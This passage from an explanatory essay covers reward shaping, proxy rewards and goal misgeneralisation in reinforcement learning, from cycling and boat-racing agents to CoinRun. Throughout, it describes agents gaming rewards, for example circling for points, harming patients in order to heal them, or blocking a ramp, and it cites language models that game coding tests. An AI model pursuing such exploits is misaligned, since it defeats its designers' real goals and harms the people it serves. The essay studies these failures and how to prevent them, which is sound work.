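A wrong guess about why a player heals could do more damage. When the creature watches a player heal an injured villager, it cannot see whether the player wants the villager to be well or just enjoys casting miracles. If it guesses that the player enjoys casting miracles, it may want to heal whether or not anyone needs it.

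Suppose nobody is injured, so the player drops a villager from a height to have someone to heal. The creature sees the player hurt the villager and then heal them. It could not have devised that sequence itself, but it might be able to copy it, since players did teach their creatures compound actions. One creature learned to create a forest by miracle and then water it. Whether the creature in our example copied the drop as well as the healing would depend on why it thought the player had dropped the villager.

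Players had to infer these guesses from the creature's face, gestures and a few short messages. Molyneux told GameSpot's *Black & White 2 Updated Q&A* that players of the sequel would be able to see the creature's thoughts, teach it a particular lesson and change that lesson later.

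## Reward loops in bicycle, soccer and boat-racing agents

A player who wants to teach a Black & White creature a long trick can stroke it for each part it gets right instead of waiting for the whole trick. Researchers often train other agents in a similar way, called reward shaping, because an untrained agent may never earn the reward they care about.

Suppose a task gives a reward only after ten correct actions in a row, and the agent picks at random from three actions at each step. It will succeed about once in 59,000 attempts. With twenty actions, it will succeed about once in 3.5 billion. Failed attempts score zero, so the learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce until the first success. A small reward for each correct action lets the agent start learning almost at once, but it can also teach the agent to keep collecting small rewards instead of finishing the task.

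### A bicycle, a soccer team and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. An agent that can barely balance will seldom reach a goal by luck, so they rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but they did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

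A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every metre it moves towards a goal 1,000 metres away and loses nothing for moving back, and ignore discounting. A circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres nearer the goal on one half of the lap and takes it 60 metres back on the other, so each lap earns about 60. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000, but only once, while seventeen laps earn about 1,020.

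The soccer case is as well known, but its details are harder to establish. As teachers of reinforcement learning tell it, designers wanted an agent to score goals and added a reward for touching the ball. Repeated touches gave more reward than goals, so the agent stayed beside the ball, vibrating to keep touching it, and never tried to score.

People usually attribute the story to David Andre and Astro Teller, who built a team for the 1998 RoboCup, a competition between soccer programs. But their paper, *Evolving Team Darwin United*, does not mention the episode. It describes a scoring system in which touching the ball could never be worth as much as a goal.

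Andre and Teller used genetic programming, which breeds new programs from the ones that score best. A random program would hardly ever score a goal, so they also gave credit for simpler achievements, but limited how much each could count. Getting near the ball counted for at most a thousandth of a point, kicking it for a hundredth, and keeping it away from the team's own goal for a tenth. A goal counted for a whole point. A player could earn full credit for kicking only if the ball rolled out of kicking range, so trembling against it would not have been enough.

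Under this system, touching the ball matters only until some teams learn to score, after which goals and wins decide which programs survive. The evolved team finished in the middle of the rankings, according to the abstract of *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1998). The limits worked because Andre and Teller could rank the achievements in advance and knew that winning mattered most.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and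 went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind (2020), describe the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. That fits the game's design, since the targets lie along the course to draw players forward. But in OpenAI's account, those points were the agent's only reward. The two cases therefore need different repairs, because the bicycle agent had a goal to reach and a badly designed bonus for approaching it, whereas nothing in the boat agent's reward depended on finishing.

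OpenAI suggested several remedies. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could also rate its behaviour, and even a little such feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could infer from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish. OpenAI warned that with this last method, an agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat it as a minor mistake where the stakes are higher.

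### A score for each state

Klassen reduces the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the last. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so going forward and back earns a total of 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this forever, and it always earns more by delaying the finish.

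The designer can fix this by giving each position a score and rewarding the agent for the change in score. If the positions score 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move still earns 2 points, but a backward move now loses 4. A round trip therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added any extra reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let Φ, called the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

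F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to a reward function leaves the best policies unchanged. The reason becomes clear when we add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate state appears twice in this telescoping sum, with opposite signs, so it cancels. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀). The agent has no influence over where it starts, so the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the differences between policies unchanged.

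Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, relate this to potential energy in physics. The energy a cyclist needs to climb against gravity depends only on the heights at the start and end of the ride, and a lap that returns to its starting point gains no height. The mathematics predates its use in reinforcement learning. The notes *Reward Shaping* trace it to work by Porteus in 1975.

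Even if shaping changes every return equally, it helps because the agent gets information sooner. Suppose Φ(s) were the highest return obtainable from state s. The best action would then have an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent could judge an action by its immediate result. Designers don't know these values in advance, but a rough estimate can be enough. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, which Klassen summarises, an agent crossed a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and its moves succeeded only 80% of the time. As the potential, they used −d/0.8, where d is the distance to the goal. The agent learned faster with this estimate than without shaping, and using half the estimate also helped.

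Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains the theorem in another way. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the return that each action will bring in each state. Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose estimates start at Φ. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience corrects. A poor guess can make training much slower, but it does not change which policy is best.

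### Why other bonuses can go wrong

Ng and colleagues also proved that if a shaping reward does not have this form, there is some environment and original reward for which every policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is suboptimal without it.

The proof relies on the fact that a bonus that does not come from a potential must somewhere give different totals for two routes with the same start, end and number of steps. In Klassen's row of positions, with 3 for each forward move and nothing for a backward one, stepping forward and back earns a bonus of 3. If the agent could also stand still for two steps, it would end in the same place with no bonus.

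If the original reward makes standing still better by half the difference, 1.5 in total, the agent should stand still without the bonus. With the bonus, moving forward and back earns 3 and standing still earns 1.5, so the best policy changes. The same construction works wherever two such routes differ. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) uses a similar argument for agents whose state includes everything they have experienced so far. This extends the result to exploration bonuses, whose size depends on what the agent has already seen.

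Under the converse, other bonuses can still be harmless. A reward for each treatment, for example, is safe if the designers know both that the healer can't injure anyone and that the original reward already favours health. Ng and colleagues' proof assumed that any state might follow any other, which on a map would include teleporting between distant squares. Jenner and colleagues showed that even without such jumps, potentials are the only generally safe form as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two states that could come next.

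### The healer with a potential

In the ward with one patient, a natural choice for Φ is minus the number of missing health points. With γ at 0.9, striking a healthy patient moves Φ from 0 to −1 and earns 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9. Healing the patient on the next step earns 0 − (−1) = 1, which is worth 0.9 at the time of the strike, so the loop earns zero in total.

The table shows the same three plans as before, for a patient who arrives with three points missing.

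| Reward | Heal, then wait | Heal, then alternate strike and heal | Only wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping alone | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| −1 per missing point per step, plus shaping | 0.10 | −3.74 | −27.00 |
| +1 per point restored, plus shaping | 5.71 | 9.16 | 3.00 |

The shaping adds 3 to every plan, including the plan in which the healer does nothing. While the patient is missing three points, each step of waiting earns 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3. These rewards for leaving the patient injured add up over time to the same 3 that the other plans earn, so shaping alone gives the healer no reason to prefer any plan.

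This also explains why a penalty equal to the reward worked earlier. Together, the two amount to the plain change in health, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor. We can rewrite it as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping, which favours no plan. The remainder is a penalty of 0.1 per missing point per step, a small version of the reward for health. This penalty made striking a bad idea. In other tasks, leaving out γ could do harm, because it gives the agent a small reward for staying in any state with a high potential, even if the designers scored that state wrongly.

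The theorem's most important limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that it preserves the best policies of the original reward even if that reward is mistaken. If the original reward is given for each point restored, the loop is still the best plan, by the same 3.45 as before.

Adding a potential based on progress around the course would also have left circling the lagoon as the boat's best policy, because hitting the targets would still have earned points. The designers would have had to reward finishing the race and use the potential only as guidance. They could still have included the targets in the potential by setting Φ to the number of targets currently knocked down. The boat would then have lost those points whenever the targets reappeared.

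### When the episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves a final term, γᵀΦ(s_T), which vanishes only if the episode never ends. Most training episodes do end, and the agent's actions help determine the final state.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings. One earns no reward but has a potential of 1,000, while the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts at a potential of zero. With shaping, the worthless ending yields 1,000γ and the good one 100 + 10γ, so the agent should choose the worthless ending whenever γ is above about 0.1.

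Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when it runs out of time. Dropping the shaping reward for the last move doesn't work, because the potentials of the states just before the ending could cause the same problem. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the requirement from Wiewiora's result, in which the potential acts as a first guess at future return. No return is left once an episode has ended, so the potential there should be zero.

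In the ward, this correction can reward the healer for killing a patient. Suppose an episode ends when the patient dies, and the healer strikes a patient who has one health point left. Φ is −9 before the strike and must be 0 once the episode ends, so the fatal strike earns a shaping reward of 9. If the healer strikes the patient from seven points down to none, its earlier shaping penalties and this final reward still add up to 3, the same as for every other plan. Shaping therefore gives it no overall reason either to kill or to avoid killing. The original reward has to make killing the worse option. Even then, an agent early in training might receive the reward of 9 before it had learned to predict that killing lowers its total reward.

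The same difficulty can arise in recent applications. *PhysEDA* (2026) uses potential-based shaping to train an agent that places components on a chip, starting each time from an empty layout. It states that the best policy stays the same and that the shaping correction depends only on the final layout. But the agent chooses the final layout, so unless all finished layouts have the same potential, the correction can favour one over another, as in Grześ's example. The potential in *PhysEDA* is designed to correlate with the simulator's reward, so the correction may often favour good layouts, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

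### Changing potentials and language models

The original theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed, but designers often want to change it during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods with adaptive rewards and asks when the guarantees still hold in modern training systems. For example, the shaping terms may no longer cancel if an agent learns from a mix of stored steps, rewarded using an earlier potential, and new steps, rewarded using the current one.

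Some extensions do work. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the potential may depend on time. It also describes a less successful attempt from 2015, when Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward into a potential-based one, which would have let designers write whatever bonus they liked. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion could change the best policy, and proposed gradually reducing the shaping reward to zero by the end of training instead.

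Language models can also supply shaping rewards. In methods such as Eureka and Text2Reward, a model writes the reward function as code and then revises it. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, point out that nothing in these methods prevents a badly written reward from changing the best policy. As a safer alternative, they propose that the model divide a task into subgoals and score from 0 to 1 how close each state is to achieving the current one. These scores serve as the potential, so a wrong score should slow learning without changing the best policy.

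A test of this used a tiny environment with three states and four policies. One set of potentials was deliberately misleading, with values 10 to 20 times the size of the original reward. It lowered the best policy's return from 0.90 to −5.05, but that policy still had the highest return.

The guarantee has a gap when the subgoal changes, however. Their formula uses the same subgoal g on both sides of a step:

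F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Suppose an agent has to open a door and then fetch a ball. When the door opens, the score for "open the door" rises to 1, and the agent receives the increase as reward. On the next step, the formula should subtract that score, but it subtracts the score for "fetch the ball", which may be 0. The two terms then don't cancel, and the agent keeps a bonus for opening the door. That bonus could make opening the door worthwhile even if it leads nowhere useful.

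Hounwanou and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5, a language model, to plan 20 simple tasks in a grid world. Its plans covered 54.8% of the steps that people had listed as necessary, and added an average of 5.3 unnecessary ones. Using the new subgoal's score for the new state makes the terms cancel again. They leave testing whether the method speeds up learning to later experiments.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the theorem more modestly, for a system that learns to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks them. An ideal potential would stay high while a proof is free of errors and drop sharply at the first mistake. Calculating it would require the true value of each unfinished proof, which the system does not have. The paper therefore uses the formula as a guide to what good feedback should look like and does not claim its guarantee.

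### The goal that shaping teaches

Even a perfectly designed potential does not determine which goal an agent learns. In the ward where someone always needs treatment, the healer that wants people to be healthy and the one that wants to perform healing still earn equal returns, because potential-based shaping changes both returns by the same amount. We can use the theorem to identify the best policies for a given reward, but not to predict which of several equally good policies a network will learn, or what that policy will do in a ward where nobody is hurt.

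Shaping might still influence the outcome, because its purpose is to change what the agent learns first. With the potential used above, restoring a patient's three missing points earns shaping rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, each immediately after the agent heals. If reward strengthens whatever led to it, as Turner argues, these rewards might encourage a drive to heal before the agent has learned much about the value of health. The effect should weaken as the agent gets better at predicting its return, since the shaping shifts the value of every action in a given state equally. But by then the agent may already have acquired the drive, which would not lower its score in a ward full of injured people.

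## Proxy rewards in simulated patients, traffic and epidemics

The bicycle and boat agents were single cases that researchers came across while working on something else. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) produced such failures deliberately to find out whether more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more. They used four simulated tasks, each with a true reward that represented what the designers wanted and a similar but flawed proxy reward. They trained the agents on the proxy and could then score every agent on both rewards.

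In the traffic task, the agent drove some of the cars and a model of human behaviour drove the others. The true reward favoured short journeys, but one proxy used the average speed of all cars instead. In the epidemic task, the agent set the level of lockdown in a simulated COVID-19 outbreak. The true reward combined health, economic and political costs, but one proxy left out the political cost. A third agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and a fourth played the Atari game River Raid, where the true reward combined points with smooth flying.

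Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies and varied the agents' ability in four ways: the size of the neural network, the length of training, how finely the agent could control its actions, and the amount of noise in its observations. For five of the nine proxies, optimising the proxy lowered the true reward. In four of those five, the drop came with an abrupt change in behaviour.

The clearest change was in traffic, where the agent's car had to join a highway from a ramp. Small networks merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Merging slows the cars on the highway, which outnumber those on the ramp, so stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and two on the ramp. If everyone merges and drives at 15 metres per second, the average speed is 15. If the first car on the ramp stops, neither ramp car arrives, but the ten on the highway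 speed up to 25 and the average rises to about 20.8.

### The insulin case

The diabetes task is the closest of the four to healing. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin leaves their blood sugar high, which does damage over time, and too much can make it dangerously low within hours. The agent uses the patient's recent blood sugar levels and insulin doses to decide how much insulin to give next.

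Pan and colleagues took the patient's expected costs as the true goal and a measure of health risk as the proxy. More capable agents lowered the risk by giving more insulin, and the costs rose. Suppose a unit of insulin costs $0.30 and an emergency visit costs $1,500. Extra insulin then pays for itself only if every 5,000 units prevent at least one visit. An agent rewarded for low risk would use 10,000 units to prevent one visit, even though they cost $3,000.

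Calling this a failure is odd, since the patient ends up healthier and many people would choose the proxy over the "true" reward. The experiment shows that the two rewards diverge, but not which one people should want.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reversed the roles, using the patient's health risk as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised the cost of insulin. A base policy that imitated a standard insulin controller scored −72,600 on the true reward. An agent trained on the proxy scored −599,000, more than eight times as bad, while one trained directly on health scored −43,400.

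An agent can do this much harm without any single dose looking strange, because blood sugar carries over from one step to the next. Suppose food raises a much simplified patient's blood sugar by 40 milligrams per decilitre at each step and each unit of insulin lowers it by 10, so four units keep it steady. An agent that gives 3.9 units to save a little money lets it rise by 1 per step. After 100 steps, a patient who started at 120 is at 220, well above the usual upper limit of about 180, although each dose was only 2.5% too small.

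Neither agent gains anything from having a sick patient to treat, so neither has an incentive to harm patients in order to heal them. Rewarding an agent each time it brought high blood sugar back to normal would create that incentive.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Designers would like a proxy that never misleads, however capable the agent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that such proxies hardly exist. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

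J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under each function. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this pair of rewards is unhackable, because the loss of a clean kitchen can at most cancel the gain from cleaning another room. If the proxy also gives nothing for the bedroom, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but is worth less to the owner.

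Even the first proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, scores 0.6 on the proxy, while one that cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day scores 0.5. But the owner prefers the second robot, valuing it at 1.5 and the first at 0.6.

The theorem generalises this. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it preserves the ranking, but a proxy that simplifies the true reward does not.

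If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, they must rank policies the same way. This can be shown briefly for policies that can remember a coin toss. The two rewards must share a best policy and a worst one. An agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between these two, and adjusting the weight gives any return in between. For any other policy, one weight matches its return under the first reward and one matches its return under the second. If these weights differ, a coin weighted halfway between them does better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, which makes the pair hackable. So the two weights must be equal for every policy, and both rewards rank policies by that weight. Skalse and colleagues use a geometric argument to extend this to policies without memory.

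It does not help to consider only policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. But if the agent has to choose from a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, as with the robot that either cleaned or didn't.

The theorem guarantees only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will find it. It also counts harmless disagreements between the two rewards. An agent that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would score badly on a dishwashing reward and very well on its owner's true one. That is enough to make the pair of rewards hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict".

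### Why a proxy helps first and then hurts

Training on a proxy often improves the true reward for a while before making it worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

Suppose a healer works six hours a day and earns one point per treatment. Treating an injured villager takes two hours. The healer can also talk a healthy villager into a needless treatment, which takes one hour. There are plenty of injured villagers, and the designers care only about them. At the start of training, the healer averages half a treatment of each kind per day. Both kinds earn the same, so training increases both equally until the healer gives two of each per day, which fills its six hours. From then on, it can raise its score only by replacing the treatment of an injured villager with two needless ones, and it ends up giving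 six needless treatments a day and none to the injured.

| Stage of training | Injured treated | Needless treatments | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hours full | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| End | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same geometry applies to reinforcement learning in general, at least in finite environments. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, with the rewards as weights, so a reward function is effectively a direction in which to move. The occupancy measures of all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces, as the healer's options do under the six-hour limit.

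Suppose training starts inside the shape and climbs the proxy as steeply as it can. If the true and proxy directions are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward must rise at first. When training reaches a face of the shape, it has to turn and move along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each later face, where training has to turn again.

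Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. Training should end once the gain in proxy reward, divided by the distance the policy has moved, drops below

sin θ × |R|

where |R| is the length of the proxy direction and θ is the largest angle that the designers think might separate it from the true one. For the healer the angle is 45 degrees and |R| is √2, so the threshold is 1. While both kinds of treatment increase, the gain is about 1.41. When the healer starts swapping injured villagers for well ones it falls to about 0.45, and training stops with two injured villagers treated a day. Designers who believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees would use a threshold of about 0.25 and carry on to the bad end.

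The rule is cautious, since the healer could have treated three injured villagers a day. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, it prevented every fall in the true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

### Sudden changes as ability grows

The healer also shows why a small gain in ability can change behaviour completely. Suppose it needs three hours to persuade and treat a healthy villager. It then scores highest by treating three injured people a day. As it becomes more persuasive, this remains its best plan until a needless treatment takes less than two hours. When the time falls from 2.1 hours to 1.9, the best plan switches from treating three injured villagers to giving about 3.2 needless treatments and helping no one. The healer's score rises by about 5%, while the true reward falls from its maximum to zero.

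Someone monitoring the true reward would see no warning while the healer was still bad at talking. Pan and colleagues noted that this is a problem for safety monitoring. They proposed building detectors for aberrant policies and offered several as baselines.

Language models have since shown similar thresholds. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models visibly gamed their tests only above a certain size. Those models could also predict, when probed directly, what the grader would accept. A sudden onset may still be predictable. *SimHack* (2026) describes a method that forecasts, before reinforcement learning begins, when detectable reward hacking will appear. Its forecasts tracked shifts in onset when the researchers changed the model's size or learning rate.

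More ability can sometimes narrow the gap between the proxy and the real goal. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of the same specification. Weak and strong models both get nearly full marks on the visible tests, but strong models do better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores is smaller, though never zero. One reading is that ability helps with both the real task and the exploit, and the outcome depends on which becomes the easier way to score. On the highway, parking on the ramp scored higher than good driving however well the agent could drive, whereas in coding, a program that works also passes the visible tests.

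### Staying close to a known policy

Skalse and colleagues' definition rules out nearly every proxy, so it can't separate reasonable ones from bad ones. Laidlaw and colleagues start instead from how designers choose a proxy. Designers imagine ordinary behaviour and pick something that correlates with what they want. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speeds correlate with shorter journeys.

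Laidlaw and colleagues call a function a correlated proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy meets. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations, each proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down when an agent optimised the proxy.

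The definition suggests a remedy, which is to let the agent pursue the proxy but penalise it for visiting situations that the base policy rarely meets. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the departure by the χ² divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ μ(s,a)² / μ_base(s,a) − 1

Here μ(s,a) is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ_base(s,a) is the same for the base policy. They prove that

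true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

with each gain measured against the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward concerned.

Suppose the insulin patient's blood sugar is high 1% of the time under the base policy, and a new policy changes only that share. If the share rises to 5%, χ² is about 0.16. With r at 0.8, the formula then guarantees that the true reward improves if the proxy rises by more than 0.24 standard deviations. If the share rises to 50%, χ² is about 24 and the proxy would have to rise by more than 2.95 standard deviations. χ² is infinite if the new policy meets a situation that the base policy never meets. Keeping a healer close to a base policy that never hits anyone would therefore prevent it from hitting people, but also from trying new and better treatments.

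Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, which compares the two policies' choices at each step. Giving the simplified patient 3.9 units instead of 4 would incur almost no penalty. The table gives the median true reward in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments; higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
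| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

For the simulated insulin patient, the occupancy penalty recovered most of the possible improvement, while the penalty on choices did no better than the base policy. Both penalties worked in the traffic simulation. In the epidemic simulation, neither performed nearly as well as the agent trained on the true reward.

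These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Designers who could measure the true reward would not need a proxy. The choice of strength matters a great deal. In traffic, an occupancy penalty with a strength of 0.00004 gave the −1,150 in the table, while a quarter of that strength gave −54,350, almost as bad as no penalty.

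*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on this by training the agent against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting penalty is similar but subtracts the square of the proxy gain from χ², so it penalises departures from the base policy less when they raise the proxy. Agents trained this way had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The designers still have to supply a base policy and a guess at the correlation r.

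### Are the proxies hand-picked?

One objection is that these experiments were designed to produce failures. Pan and colleagues wrote their proxies by hand to study misspecification, though four of the nine did no harm. Laidlaw and colleagues say they tuned their training settings to ensure that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. That is reasonable when testing a remedy, but it means we can't use their results to estimate how often real rewards fail.

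Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe the usual way to design a reward, which is to write one, train an agent, watch what it does, and edit the reward to remove whatever went wrong. They think this can eventually produce a usable reward, but slowly and only with expertise that many designers lack.

Their own method partly automates the routine. It shows a judge pairs of runs, one from the agent trained on the proxy and one from a reference policy, and learns a correction to the proxy from the judge's preferences. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward for the worse run rather than raise it for the better one. On benchmarks from Pan and colleagues' work, it needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch, although the judge was simulated and had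 access to the true reward. A few corrections were often enough, which suggests that a bad proxy may be wrong in only a few places and so partly supports the objection.

The best reply comes from Karwowski and colleagues, who drew true rewards at random rather than picking them by hand. They used small grid worlds, trees and other artificial environments, and made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, so the effect does not need a specially chosen proxy. The 19.3% figure is not an estimate for real projects, where designers put thought into the reward but the environments are far larger.

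I would therefore treat the experiments as good evidence of how proxies fail, but weak evidence of how often they do. Revising a reward can also miss failures that appear only in larger models, as in the traffic case. A team that tested the average-speed reward on a small neural network would have seen the car merge properly and found nothing to change. They would have seen the blocked ramp only after approving the reward and training a larger network on it.

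## CoinRun, where the reward was right and the goal was wrong

In the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations, agents did harm by earning a flawed reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the reward had no flaw, but an agent went wrong and passed it up. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which is what the designers want the player to do. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that ran past the coin, in the first published demonstration of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning.

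### Moving the coin

The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. A program generated the levels with varied layouts, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few. But the coin always stood at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an "actor", which chooses the actions, alongside a "critic", which predicts the return.

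The researchers then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. A run that misses the coin scores 0 under the original reward, so this is goal misgeneralisation rather than reward hacking.

It is harder to say how often the agent ignored the coin, because it often picks up a coin that just happens to be in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from being better at staying alive. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The agent died or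 got stuck in some of the 41% of levels where it got no coin, so 41% is not the rate at which it ran past the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. If an agent that always runs to the end picked up half the misplaced coins by accident, it would miss one coin in every hundred levels and lose only 1% of its reward. In CoinRun, even a loss that small was enough to change what the agent learned.

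### Cheese in a corner and a yellow line

The same researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner in testing, wherever the cheese was. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a square region around the corner. The mouse did better with larger regions, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then a poor guide to where the cheese was.

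In another version, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it couldn't rely on location. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and nothing in training distinguished the two.

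Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found a more complicated explanation for such agents' behaviour than a preference for colour over shape. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow object appears in both the red and green grids, and either grid is enough to find a yellow line.

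Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line and others still chose the gem. The researchers think that agents which had learned to find the target in the image's grid of green values went for the green line, while those using the grid of red values went for the gem. In a further experiment with plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. This supports the explanation, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

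A designer who tested one trained agent could therefore be wrong about the next, even after repeating the training exactly. Rare cases are harder to catch. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. However, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape generally mattered more than colour in its mazes.

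### A goal, a habit or an unnoticed coin

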